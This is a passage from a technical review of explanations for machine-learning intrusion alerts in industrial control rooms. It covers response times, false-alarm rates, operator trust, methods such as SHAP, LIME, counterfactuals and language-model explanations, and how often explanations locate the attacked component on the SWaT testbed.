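# Explanations for AI Security Alerts in Control Rooms: Effects on Operator Trust and Response Times

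## Who receives AI security alerts, and what counts as a response time?

Power grids, water works and chemical plants run on industrial control systems, which are the computers, networks, sensors and actuators that keep a physical process operating as intended. Engineers can set a machine-learning model to monitor such a system and raise an alert when network traffic or sensor readings suggest an attack. An alert that comes from a model trained on data, rather than from a hand-written rule, is a learned intrusion alert. An explanation is the information shown with the alert about why the model raised it, such as a list of the sensors that contributed most to the model's score.

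Explanations are meant to help people judge alerts faster and more accurately. This is hard to test because a screen that shows an explanation usually provides other help too. A control room might respond faster because it has AI help of any kind, because the system recommends actions, or because the system explains its alerts. Only the last of these is an effect of explanation. Response times are also hard to interpret without knowing who read the alert and when timing started and stopped.

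### Operators and security analysts

The 2023 guide to securing this kind of technology from NIST, the US standards institute, is built around the control loop. A sensor measures a value, such as the temperature in a reactor, and sends it to a controller. The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve or a circuit breaker. Each cycle of the loop takes between milliseconds and minutes. A refinery's loops are all on one site, but those of a grid or pipeline are spread across a region, so a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers their readings into one control centre. NIST's example centre polls its field devices at intervals such as 5 or 60 seconds, so a reading can be a minute old before anyone sees it.

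The operator runs the process from the control centre, using screens that show current values, their history and a list of alarms. The operator can also use these screens to change a set point or open a breaker, but they show little network traffic. A security analyst, usually in a security operations centre, instead sees logs, connections between machines and alerts from many detectors. The analyst can dismiss or escalate an alert, or ask someone to isolate a machine, but seldom has any way to move a valve. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* (2026), a Riga Technical University systematic review of 40 studies, places the security operations centre in the company's business network, separated by a buffer zone from the operator's console.

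Analysts and operators also differ on what counts as a sensible precaution. In ordinary office computing, as NIST describes it, protecting data comes first and rebooting a machine is an acceptable response. In a plant, human safety comes first and the process second, and staff often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Disconnecting a suspicious computer is routine for an analyst, but an operator may have good reason to refuse if that computer controls a running reactor.

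*Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, gives the definition used in the international alarm standards, which is that an alarm goes to the operator, indicates something abnormal, and requires a timely response. Information meant for an engineer or a manager is not an alarm. An intrusion alert from a machine-learning model therefore counts as an alarm if it appears on the operator's list, but not if it goes to an analyst's queue. Britain's Health and Safety Executive holds, in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, that every alarm should have a defined response. So before an alert such as "unusual traffic near pump station 4" goes live, someone has to decide how the operator should respond to it, which no explanation method will do for them.

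### What the detectors watch, and why they are so often wrong

One kind of detector monitors which machines on the network exchange messages, how often, and with what commands. It can flag a laptop that has never before contacted a controller, or a burst of commands that change settings. The other kind monitors the physical process. If water is flowing into a tank and the outlet is shut, the level should rise. If the reported level stays flat, either the sensor has failed or someone is feeding in false values. NIST lists false information among the incidents a plant may face. Attackers can use it to hide their changes or to provoke operators into a harmful action. A process detector may catch this even when the operator's screen looks normal, but it can't catch an intruder who has not yet touched the process. Only a network detector is useful at that stage.

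Research has favoured the physical side. Of the ten recent studies covered in *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS*, eight used process measurements and only two used the meaning of industrial protocol commands. The network side of many research systems may therefore miss an attacker who sends valid commands for malicious purposes.

Plants rarely have recordings of attacks on their own systems, so engineers commonly train these models on data from normal operation alone. The model scores new data by how far it departs from normal and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hand-written signatures of known attacks produce few false alarms but miss new attacks. Anomaly detectors can catch new attacks, but they miss some. One system in the review, which combined the two approaches, detected 99–100% of known attack patterns and about 73% of new ones.

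Anomaly detectors raise false alarms because abnormal activity is not always hostile. A pump replacement, a software update or an engineer working late can all trigger an alert. Over months, the plant changes but the model does not, so the mismatch between them grows, a problem known as concept drift. Noisy sensors, lost packets and unsynchronised clocks add to the problem. Engineers can raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks.

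In laboratory tests, systems that combine detection methods have a false-positive rate, the share of normal cases flagged, of 0.8–2.1%. At those rates, a detector that gives one verdict a minute, or 1,440 a day, would produce between 12 and 30 false alerts daily. If a real attack came once a year and lasted an hour, and the detector caught every minute of it, even the lower rate would mean 60 true alerts and about 4,200 false ones that year, so about 1.4% of alerts would be real. A real product would merge neighbouring alerts and do better than this rough estimate. According to the review, however, the usual test data, recorded on water-treatment and water-distribution testbeds, contain far more attack time than a working plant ever sees, and field performance is less certain. Whoever receives these alerts can expect most of them to be false.

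The alerts would join alarm lists that are already too long. HPOG, a human-factors group for the oil and gas industry, lists a recommended average of 144 alarms a day and an actual average of 2,000 in the power sector, or one every 43 seconds. The recommended peak is 10 alarms in ten minutes, and the power sector's is 350. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as its example of an alarm flood, when alarms come faster than an operator can manage. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes an Esso incident whose investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a single 12-hour shift. The imaginary detector's 12 to 30 false alerts would equal between 8% and 21% of the recommended 144 alarms a day.

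### The stages of a response

A person has to notice an alert, read it, work out what is happening, decide what to do, and do it before the alert leads to any change in the plant. Any of these steps can go wrong. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. One group had an AI system that recommended actions.

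Several participants did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Others misread the name of an alarm and opened the wrong procedure. People whose alarm list had no priorities worked out by trial and error which alarm mattered. Some participants were unsure what their actions would do, so they abandoned the recommended steps and took different ones, which were sometimes wrong. Some users of the AI system skipped crucial steps and so failed to fix the fault. The scenarios involved equipment failures rather than attacks, but the stages of responding are the same.

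Written as a sum, response time is

T = t(notice) + t(read) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act),

and after that the process needs time of its own to come back to normal. An explanation works on the middle terms. It may shorten diagnosis, and it certainly adds something to read. It does nothing for an alert that nobody has noticed, or for the drive to a substation. The computing time hardly matters: *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* puts fast versions of one common attribution method, which scores each input by its contribution to the alert, at 10–50 milliseconds per alert on suitable hardware.

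Two studies can both report "response time" but measure different stages of the response. When researchers ask analysts to classify alerts, the clock typically starts when the alert opens and stops when the participant clicks "attack" or "false alarm". This covers reading, diagnosis and part of deciding. It leaves out acting, and also noticing, since the participant is already waiting for the alert. When researchers time how long operators take to correct a process, the clock runs from the start of the alarm until the operator takes the right action or the value returns to range, so it covers every stage.

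If an explanation cuts classification from 60 seconds to 40, the value of that saving depends on how long the rest of the response takes and how much time the operator has. If the alert has already waited 15 minutes in a queue, and 25 minutes of telephoning and switching follow, the whole response shrinks from 41 minutes to 40 minutes and 40 seconds, a reduction of less than 1%. If the operator has only two minutes in all, the same 20 seconds are a sixth of the time available.

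The 2022 edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's alarm standard (IEC, 2022) treats an unacknowledged alarm, an acknowledged alarm and a return to normal as separate states. Researchers can use the changes between these states as ready-made time stamps. However, an acknowledgement is only a click, so it is evidence that somebody noticed the alarm but not that they understood it.

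### How much time there is

Automatic equipment responds to the fastest events without human involvement. When a short circuit hits a power line, a protective relay detects it and opens a breaker. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* describes a real fault in which one relay operated in 1.56 milliseconds and the fault was gone after 24.36 milliseconds, nearly all of which was the time the breaker needed to open. In the US, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission requires owners to set certain relays so that they reliably detect every fault without interfering with operators' ability to protect the system. Chemical plants have an equivalent in safety instrumented systems, which bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. In all these cases, an explanation is useful only afterwards, when someone wants to know what happened.

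Grid operators work on a timescale of minutes. NERC is the body that writes reliability rules for the North American grid. Under version 6 of its *Transmission Operations* standard, the operator of a transmission system must make sure that someone assesses the system's condition at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment covers operating limits, loads, generation and the layout of the network (NERC, 2017). If a limit has been crossed, the operator must start the plan for dealing with it. The most critical limits, those where a breach could endanger the wider interconnected grid, also have a maximum breach duration, called Tv, after which the risk is greater than acceptable. Tv may never exceed 30 minutes (FERC, 2008). Even within that time, FERC understood a breach to be tolerable only in the limited period after something has failed and while operators are acting to end it.

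That 30-minute clock starts when the grid crosses the limit, whether or not a detector has flagged anything. An alert from a machine-learning detector that arrives an hour earlier gives the operator extra time. If the alert arrives just as the grid crosses the limit and an analyst holds it for 20 minutes, the operator has only ten minutes left to act.

Plants have no universal figure for how quickly operators must respond to an alarm. HSE asks for alarm levels that give operators enough time to respond before the condition escalates, but it doesn't set a number of minutes because that depends on the process. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, the engineers Akintoye and Harrow start from the process safety time, roughly the interval between a failure and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes. They add that designers too often give it little attention. In the usual sequence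 described in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a value drifts past the alarm level, then the level at which the automatic trip acts, and then the point where the plant is unsafe. The operator has the time between alarm and trip to respond, which may be short. The trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* gives the example of an alarm at 180 °C after which an operator has two minutes to close a valve by hand. The company may count that operator as a layer of protection only if tests and training show that people consistently close the valve in time.

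HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits an ordinary safety alarm that relies on an operator's response with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. The safety case must therefore assume that the equipment and operator together will fail at least one time in ten. A company that wants to claim a larger reduction has to meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

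### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other, according to an alert published the following February by the US government's response team for industrial control systems. The intruders used remote access to open breakers much as an operator would. Protective relays did not stop them, because opening a breaker on command is not an electrical fault. The intruders also wiped computers and corrupted the devices linking control centres to substations, which kept operators from closing the breakers remotely. Crews had to drive out and close them by hand, and power returned hours later.

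This attack had two stages, each with a different time limit for responding. In the first, the intruders spent months inside the companies' networks, collecting passwords and studying the systems. During that stage, an analyst could have taken a day to investigate an alert that clearly explained why a remote login was odd, and still have responded in time.

Once the breakers began to open, the operators had only minutes, and they no longer needed help with diagnosis. Staff at one company could see the cursor moving across the screen with nobody's hand on the mouse, but they had no way to act. An attribution chart would not have helped at that stage. An early warning tied to a rehearsed response, such as cutting every remote connection, might have saved some of the substations, though this is a guess that can't be tested.

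### Speed against accuracy

More checking usually makes a judgement better and always makes it later. Roughly, the expected loss after t minutes of checking is

p(t) × W + D(t),

where p(t) is the chance that the action is wrong, W is what a wrong action costs, and D(t) is the damage that the delay has let in. Checking pays for as long as the first part falls faster than the second part rises. Some invented numbers: an unnecessary shutdown costs $500,000, and two more minutes of checking would cut the chance of ordering one from 20% to 10%. Those two minutes are worth $50,000. If the process is stable, the operator should take them. If the reactor will trip by itself in ninety seconds, they are worth nothing.

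In an experiment, participants who respond faster with an explanation but make more mistakes may only have traded accuracy for speed, which telling them to hurry could also have achieved. Better evidence that an explanation helps is a gain in speed at equal accuracy, or in accuracy at equal speed. A control room would need to know both, so a study that reports only one is incomplete.

Better information can improve both speed and accuracy. In a simulated plant study by Amazu and colleagues, participants without alarm priorities took longer to react and respond than the other groups. They were also the ones who settled on the wrong procedure, failed, and had to go back for the right one, which added to their response times. A list that showed critical alarms in red helped the other groups, though it did not use AI or explain the alarms.

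### Trust and reliance

Studies of explanations often report that people trusted the system more. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is how people use the system's advice, which only their behaviour can show. The two don't always change together. Amazu and colleagues judged that trust played a central role in whether participants used the AI's suggestions, and many participants preferred the written procedures on their screen. Yet some turned to the AI when they saw that they had no time to work through a procedure. Time pressure had raised their reliance, but nothing suggests that it had raised their trust. These were the experimenters' observations, not a measured comparison, though the pattern is plausible.

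Greater trust can lead to worse decisions when a system is sometimes wrong. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct. An operator who accepts them all acts correctly 80 times. A second operator accepts 75 of the correct recommendations and 5 of the incorrect ones. If rejecting an incorrect recommendation leads to the right action, and rejecting a correct one leads to the wrong action, the second operator acts correctly 90 times, despite accepting fewer recommendations and quite possibly reporting less trust. Accepting an incorrect recommendation is over-reliance. The first operator does this 20 times and the second does it 5 times.

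The point is even clearer for intrusion alerts, because so few of them are real. At the rate worked out above, about 1.4% of alerts are genuine, so an operator who believed every alert would be wrong about more than 98 in 100. Dismissing every alert would be correct for those false alarms but would miss any real attack.

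## How is an explanation of an alert produced?

A detector may take in 51 readings and output a single alert score, such as 0.9, which alone does little to help anyone tell a real attack from a false alarm. Engineers therefore add a second program that runs after the alert and works out how the readings led to the alert score. Most such programs produce an attribution, which is a score for each input's contribution. Others compute what would have had to be different to avoid the alert, or turn attributions into sentences.

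All of these programs examine the model rather than the plant, so a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what the model computed, can still name a sensor that no attacker touched.

### Reconstruction error

The cheapest attribution comes with a common kind of detector, the autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses its inputs into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. Like other anomaly detectors, it learns from normal operation alone, so it rebuilds abnormal readings badly. The alert score is the sum of the squared gaps between each reading x(i) and its rebuilt value x′(i):

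score = Σ (x(i) − x′(i))².

When an autoencoder's anomaly score is the sum of the sensors' squared reconstruction errors, ranking those errors shows which sensors contributed most, with no further computation. Suppose, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a flow sensor reads 0.8 and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.7, while a tank level sensor reads 0.2 and is reconstructed as 0.6. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16, so the tank level accounts for 94% of the score. The operator learns which reading is furthest from its expected value, and what that value was.

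The explanation can point to the wrong sensor because an autoencoder rebuilds every reading from all the others. If the tank level is 0.2, a false inflow reading can pull the rebuilt level up to 0.6. The level sensor then has the largest error, although it is working correctly.

### Shapley values

When several sensors jointly contribute to an alert, it is not obvious how much each contributed. The Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this rule to machine learning under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the alert's score and the model's average score.

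Let v(S) be the score when the model receives the real readings from a set of sensors S and typical values for all the others. With n sensors, the Shapley value of sensor i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of sensors in the set. The second bracket is the rise in the score when the real reading of i joins the set. The first is a weight, which makes the whole sum an average over all the orders in which the real readings could join.

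An invented detector with two sensors shows the arithmetic. The score is 0.1 with typical values for both, 0.3 with only the real flow reading, 0.5 with only the real level reading and 0.9 with both. If flow joins first, it adds 0.2, and if it joins second, it adds 0.4. Level adds 0.4 or 0.6. So

φ(flow) = ½ (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3,

φ(level) = ½ (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5.

They add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The operator would typically see them as two bars, with the level bar longer.

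The bars do not show how much of the score depends on the two readings occurring together. Taken separately, the flow reading adds 0.2 and the level reading adds 0.4. Another 0.2 appears only when both real readings are present, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. A different detector, with v(flow) = 0.4, v(level) = 0.6 and no joint effect, would give the same two bars. This matters for security alerts because a flat tank level during inflow is suspicious due to the disagreement between the two readings, which neither bar represents.

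Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values have three properties together: they sum to the model's output, they give nothing to an absent input, and they never fall for an input when the model changes to give it a larger effect. These properties make the division fair for a given v, but v depends on what the software puts in place of a missing reading. A common shortcut fills the gap with values from other moments and ignores the dependence between a plant's sensors. The software may then pair a running pump with zero flow, so that part of the attribution comes from the model's response to a state that the plant never enters.

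Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, present a method that recovers some of the relationship between readings. Their program selects the readings with the largest reconstruction errors and applies SHAP to each rebuilt value instead of to the alert score. In the tank above, inputs that raised the rebuilt level towards 0.6 would count as contributing to the anomaly, and inputs that lowered it towards 0.2 as offsetting it. If the inflow accounted for most of the increase, the operator can see that the level is low for that inflow and knows to check both instruments. Experts at a car manufacturer gave positive feedback on such explanations, but they were monitoring costs, which is very different from control-room work.

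### From exact values to usable ones

The exact calculation runs the model once for every set of inputs, so n inputs need 2ⁿ runs. Ten sensors need 1,024 runs, and 51 sensors and actuators need about 2.25 quadrillion, which would take 71 years at a million runs a second. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case.

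Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, runs the model on only a sample of the sets. It then fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients approximate the Shapley values. The regression gives the most weight to sets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs. Tree SHAP is a faster version that uses the branching structure of models built from decision trees.

Oswal, Shinde and Murli (2025), in *Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems*, combined an autoencoder with Kernel SHAP on data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed in Singapore. The testbed has 25 sensors and 26 actuators, all recorded once a second. The autoencoder examines 12 seconds at a time, so each window holds 12 × 51 = 612 numbers. For the "typical values", they condensed the normal data into 100 representative windows. An exact calculation would need more than 10^184 sets of inputs. Kernel SHAP approximated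 it with about 9,400 model runs per window.

The detector caught 31 of 41 attacks, and the other ten produced no alert to explain. In one detected attack, a false reading from a chemical analyser caused a dosing pump to shut down and the water quality to change. The analyser had the highest average attribution, about 14 times that of the pump, which ranked second. That ranking would direct an operator to the right instrument, but it does not show that the false reading stopped the pump, because the chart would look the same if cause and effect were reversed. The paper mentions favourable comments from specialists but describes no test with them, and leaves user studies to future work.

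### Local surrogate models

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the detector, near one alert, with a model simple enough to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the steps. The program makes thousands of copies of the alert's input with some components removed or changed, and runs the detector on each one. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. Then it fits a linear model g, limited to a handful of inputs, which makes

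Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible. Here f(z) is the detector's score for copy z, g(z) is the simple model's score and π(z) is the weight. The coefficients of g are the explanation. An analyst might learn that this alert's score would drop by 0.4 without a burst of write commands, and would hardly move without the unusual packet sizes.

A straight-line model fits badly if the detector's response is strongly curved even close to the alert. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can measure how well the model fits and show this to the user. The explanation also depends on how the copies are made. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares standard LIME with a version that accounts for network protocols when making the copies. In six settings, standard LIME had ranked the same inputs highest in every repeated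 run, but with the protocol-aware version the average overlap between runs was only 0.575, where 1 is perfect. An explanation may therefore be the same each time because of how the copies were made.

Readers also have to understand the inputs. *Explainable AI-Driven Threat Detection and Response for Industrial IoT* (Khandan, Beyazgul and colleagues, 2025) shows a LIME chart for an alert about a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a system with traffic. The leading inputs include the share of bytes sent by the source and the rate at which a processor switches between tasks. A security analyst could use these inputs, but an operator probably could not. The meaning of the colours also varies between papers. Red bars push the verdict towards "normal" in the same paper's SHAP chart for a harmless record, but they push the score towards "anomaly" in the SHAP chart in *ASTRO* (2026),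 which describes a detector for attacks on water plants.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs, ideally the smallest, that would have produced a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000 and everything else stayed the same. The applicant does not need to know how the model works inside.

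The two-sensor detector can also supply counterfactuals. Suppose it raises an alert when the score is above 0.4. A typical level reading would have lowered the score to 0.3 and prevented the alert, but a typical flow reading would have lowered it only to 0.5, which is still above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.6, a typical reading from either sensor would have prevented the alert, even though SHAP attributes a much larger share to level than to flow. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that a varied set is often more informative than the closest one alone.

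Acting on a counterfactual explanation is riskier in a control room than in a bank. A loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have led to approval can try to earn more, but an operator who reads "no alert if the level had been 0.6" should not fill the tank until the display shows 0.6. If an attacker has falsified the level reading, the tank may already be nearly full. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual describes only the system's model of the world, which need not match reality, and that producing one takes no knowledge of causes. *ASTRO* discusses its SHAP, LIME and counterfactual outputs under the heading of "actionable recourse", a phrase that suits a loan applicant much better than an operator, who still has to find out what is physically wrong and choose a safe response.

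### Language models that write the explanation

Language models can turn a list of sensor codes and decimals into sentences. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a design for energy systems that does this. Its language model receives the type of predictive model, the inputs ranked by SHAP value, the direction in which each input pushed the prediction, and scores for the explanation's reliability, but no charts. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong and Youssef (2026) also use a language model for the detection itself. It classifies traffic in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, as normal or critical and cites the parts of the message that support the classification. They intend these records as signals for an audit, not as full explanations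 for people.

Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, keeps the decision away from the language model. Fixed statistical detectors first decide whether an odd reading comes from a change in the process, a failing instrument or corruption of the data on its way to the screen, or else leave the cause undetermined. The language model receives that decision with its evidence and writes a short text. A program then checks the text against six rules:

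- It must have the required format.
- It must give the cause that the detectors chose.
- Every number in it must appear in the evidence.
- The next check that it recommends must suit the cause.
- No sentence may assert a different cause.
- It may not exceed 80 words.

If the text breaks a rule or the language model fails to respond, the operator gets a standard template instead.

Klymenko tested this without operators on 260 simulated incidents, which were faults and process changes rather than attacks. The language models' texts passed the rules 1,296 times out of 1,300. When the same models had to find the cause themselves from the detectors' evidence, they were right in 47–59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors, which is a good reason to leave that decision to the detectors. But the rules can't catch a wrong decision. The detectors were wrong in 26 incidents, and every accepted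 text for those incidents gave the wrong cause in fluent prose. The rules also don't check meaning. In two texts, the 40 seconds that the detectors had needed to reach a decision appeared as the time a sensor had been stuck. Klymenko, the only rater, judged 46 of 50 accepted texts faithful to the evidence.

*AXIS* (Dutta, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Glasgow that also uses SWaT, describes a more ambitious design. An autoencoder raises the alert, and a weighted average of three attribution methods, one of them reconstruction error, identifies the most suspicious component. The software looks up that component in a library of 230 documents covering equipment specifications, the connections between components and a public catalogue of attack techniques against industrial control systems. A language model then describes what happened, possible causes, likely effects and recommended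 countermeasures. The countermeasures are decision support, which a test would have to separate from the explanation.

Six people with little or no professional experience of industrial control or cybersecurity tried AXIS. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence in understanding the problem at 4.5 on average with the full text and 3.0 with only the attribution and a plant diagram. Dutta did not report whether they understood the problem correctly or how long they took. The attribution was correct for every alert they saw. In a separate trial without participants, Dutta used an attack on two chemical analysers for which the attribution had wrongly picked a third. The language model confidently described a minor disturbance in conductivity and missed the attack. When it received the top three components instead of one, it identified the right problem.

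Both designs start from data about how readings behave, whereas a diagnosis tool built on physical laws can get closer to the cause. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected the language model GPT-4 to such a tool at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. The tool compares readings with equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and each fault violates its own set of equations. When staff added a false 10 °C to one thermometer in a loop of liquid sodium, five equations failed about a minute later, and that pattern identified the thermometer. GPT-4 could then explain why the other faults did not fit. Its account of a healthy thermometer was less convincing because it described the readings as increasingly inconsistent, then concluded that the sensor was working normally. Dave and colleagues demonstrated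 the system but report no test with operators.

### How long the computing takes

Many fast methods use the model's internal structure instead of running the model thousands of times. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, for example, compare the alert with a reference input and trace the difference back through a neural network. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) tests a logic-based method that finds a minimal set of inputs sufficient to guarantee the model's verdict. The method took 1–2 milliseconds per alert, compared with about 30 for SHAP, though finding every such set could take up to 9 seconds. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, timed Tree SHAP on traffic from internet-connected devices. The measurements below come from different computers and models, so only large differences between them mean much.

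| Method | Time per explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tree SHAP, single decision tree | 1.3 ms | Tolay |
| Tree SHAP, XGBoost (trees built in sequence) | 3.3 ms | Tolay |
| Tree SHAP, random forest (many separate trees) | 126 ms | Tolay |
| DeepLIFT, protocol-aware version | 6.7 ms | *Protocol-Aware Auditing* |
| Integrated gradients, protocol-aware version | 55 ms | *Protocol-Aware Auditing* |
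| SHAP, protocol-aware version | 0.25–2.0 s | *Protocol-Aware Auditing* |
| LIME, protocol-aware version | 1.7 s | *Protocol-Aware Auditing* |
| LIME, forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop | under 3 s | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Kernel SHAP, 612 inputs | 40 s | Oswal and colleagues |
| Small language model, text only | 0.23 s | Klymenko |
| Large language model, text only | 15 s | Klymenko |
| Language model with document search | 16 s | Dutta |

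For a single alert, most of these delays are too short to matter to a person who needs tens of seconds to read and think. They matter more when alerts arrive in bulk. Tolay's random forest took 701 seconds to explain 5,000 records, while XGBoost took 1.5 seconds. The random forest was the slowest detector to explain, but it also had the lowest false-positive rate and so would waste the least of an analyst's time. Kernel SHAP on SWaT would fall behind at once, because a ten-minute attack produces about 600 overlapping windows and each takes 40 seconds to explain. Explaining all of them would take the graphics processor more than six and a half hours, so a working system would have to explain only a few.

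Language models involve a trade-off between speed and detail. Klymenko's smallest model responded in 0.23 seconds but quoted a measurement from the evidence in 14% of its texts. The largest did so in 65% but took 15 seconds. Klymenko suggests showing the template explanation immediately and replacing it when the better text is ready, so the operator never waits for an explanation before seeing the alert.

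An explanation can take longer to read than to compute. AXIS produced about 480 tokens (word fragments) per alert, or roughly 360 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, that takes a minute and a half to read, on top of the 16 seconds of computing. A grid operator with 30 minutes to end a breach has time for this, but an operator with two minutes to close a valve by hand would have only about 14 seconds left to do it.

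## Does the explanation point to the component that was attacked?

Researchers can test faithfulness on the model alone. If an attribution is faithful, replacing a high-scoring sensor's reading with a typical one should lower the alert score. Localisation accuracy is how often an explanation names the component the attacker tampered with, so measuring it requires a record of each attack. An operator choosing which valve to inspect needs explanations with high localisation accuracy.

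*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) describes an alert whose explanation may well have been faithful to the detector but would send the operator to the wrong valve. The attacker had tampered with MV303, a motorised valve in the filtration stage of SWaT, the Singapore water-treatment testbed. The explanation gave 41% of the total attribution to MV301, another valve in that stage, and MV303 was not in the top three. Nobody measured how faithful this explanation was, but if the detector had learned to rely on MV301, the high score for MV301 would accurately reflect what the model computed.

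Most of the evidence on localisation comes from SWaT. It produces about five gallons (19 litres) of clean water a minute, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025). Its six stages store raw water, dose it with chemicals, filter it, remove chlorine with ultraviolet light, remove remaining impurities by reverse osmosis, and store the clean water for distribution. The first digit of a component's number is its stage, so MV303 is in stage 3.

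For the 2015 recording, staff ran the plant normally for seven days and then attacked it over the next four days. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) counts 41 attacks, 36 of which had a physical effect. Staff logged which components they had manipulated, and researchers check explanations against that log. Studies use different subsets of the attacks, so their totals vary.

### The 2024 comparison

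Early results were encouraging but came from few attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai found the attacked component among the few largest prediction errors in eight of ten SWaT attacks, and Hwang and Lee succeeded on both attacks they tried. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) ran a much larger test in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, using 156 manipulations of single components: 43 from SWaT, 24 from a related water-distribution testbed (WADI), and 89 from a simulated chemical plant.

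Fung and colleagues trained two statistical detectors and three kinds of neural network. Each network predicts the plant's next readings from the previous 50 time steps and raises an alert when the total prediction error is too large. The simplest explanation ranks components by their own prediction error. They compared this ranking with eight attribution methods, including SHAP, LIME and two others that did well in preliminary tests (saliency maps and LEMNA). A saliency map measures how strongly a small change in each reading would change the total error. Like LIME, LEMNA fits a simple model around one alert, but it was designed for security.

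With the neural networks, the component with the largest raw error was the one attacked in only 24–39% of detected manipulations, and the top ten still missed it 28–34% of the time. The statistical detectors did worse, ranking the attacked component first in 8% and 18% of cases. A raw-error ranking only splits the alert score into its parts, so it is faithful to the score even when it fails to locate the attack.

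Fung and colleagues divided the attacked component's rank by the number of components, so that plants of different sizes could be compared, and averaged the results. A score of 0.2 means about tenth place out of 51. At the moment of the alert, raw error scored 0.14–0.19, slightly better than the more elaborate methods (SHAP, saliency maps and LEMNA), which scored 0.19–0.26.

### Later tests

Franco de la Peña and colleagues improved on SHAP with ShaTS, which groups each component's readings before calculating Shapley values. Their detector processes ten seconds of data at a time, with 69 inputs a second. Ordinary SHAP divides the score among all 690 numbers and then adds up each component's share, whereas ShaTS divides it among 44 components. For an attack on a chemical analyser called AIT504, ShaTS attributed 92% of the total to that analyser. Ordinary SHAP attributed 18% to it, slightly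 less than to an analyser three stages away.

ShaTS ranked an attacked component first in 14 of 21 detected attacks, and SHAP did so in 6. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the detector had trained on labelled attacks, and data from a single attack could fall in both the training and test sets. The researchers also averaged each component's score over the whole attack before picking the top one, which an operator could not do until the attack was over.

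Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) set a harder test on SWaT in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. They trained their detectors on normal data only and scored the explanation of each abnormal window separately. ShaTS's top three components included 39% of the attacked components, and Kernel SHAP's included 5.5%. Picking three of the 51 components at random would include 5.9% on average.

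Their own method replaces a sensor's readings with readings from the three normal periods that best match the rest of the plant at that moment. This avoids many of the impossible plant states that ordinary SHAP creates. It found 54%. All five of their detectors scored at least 0.93 on F1, which combines the share of alerts that are real with the share of attack data detected, so good detection did not guarantee good localisation.

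Studies of known faults in other machines report somewhat higher figures. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin simulated a spacecraft with one weakened thruster or reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns the craft) as it approached another spacecraft. They explained only correct detections, and counted an explanation as correct if it pointed to either the command sent to the faulty part or the part's measured output.

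| Test | Method | Counted as right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | Raw error, neural networks | Top component | 24–39% |
| Fung and colleagues | Raw error, neural networks | One of top ten | 66–72% |
| Franco de la Peña and colleagues | Kernel SHAP | Top component, whole attack | 29% |
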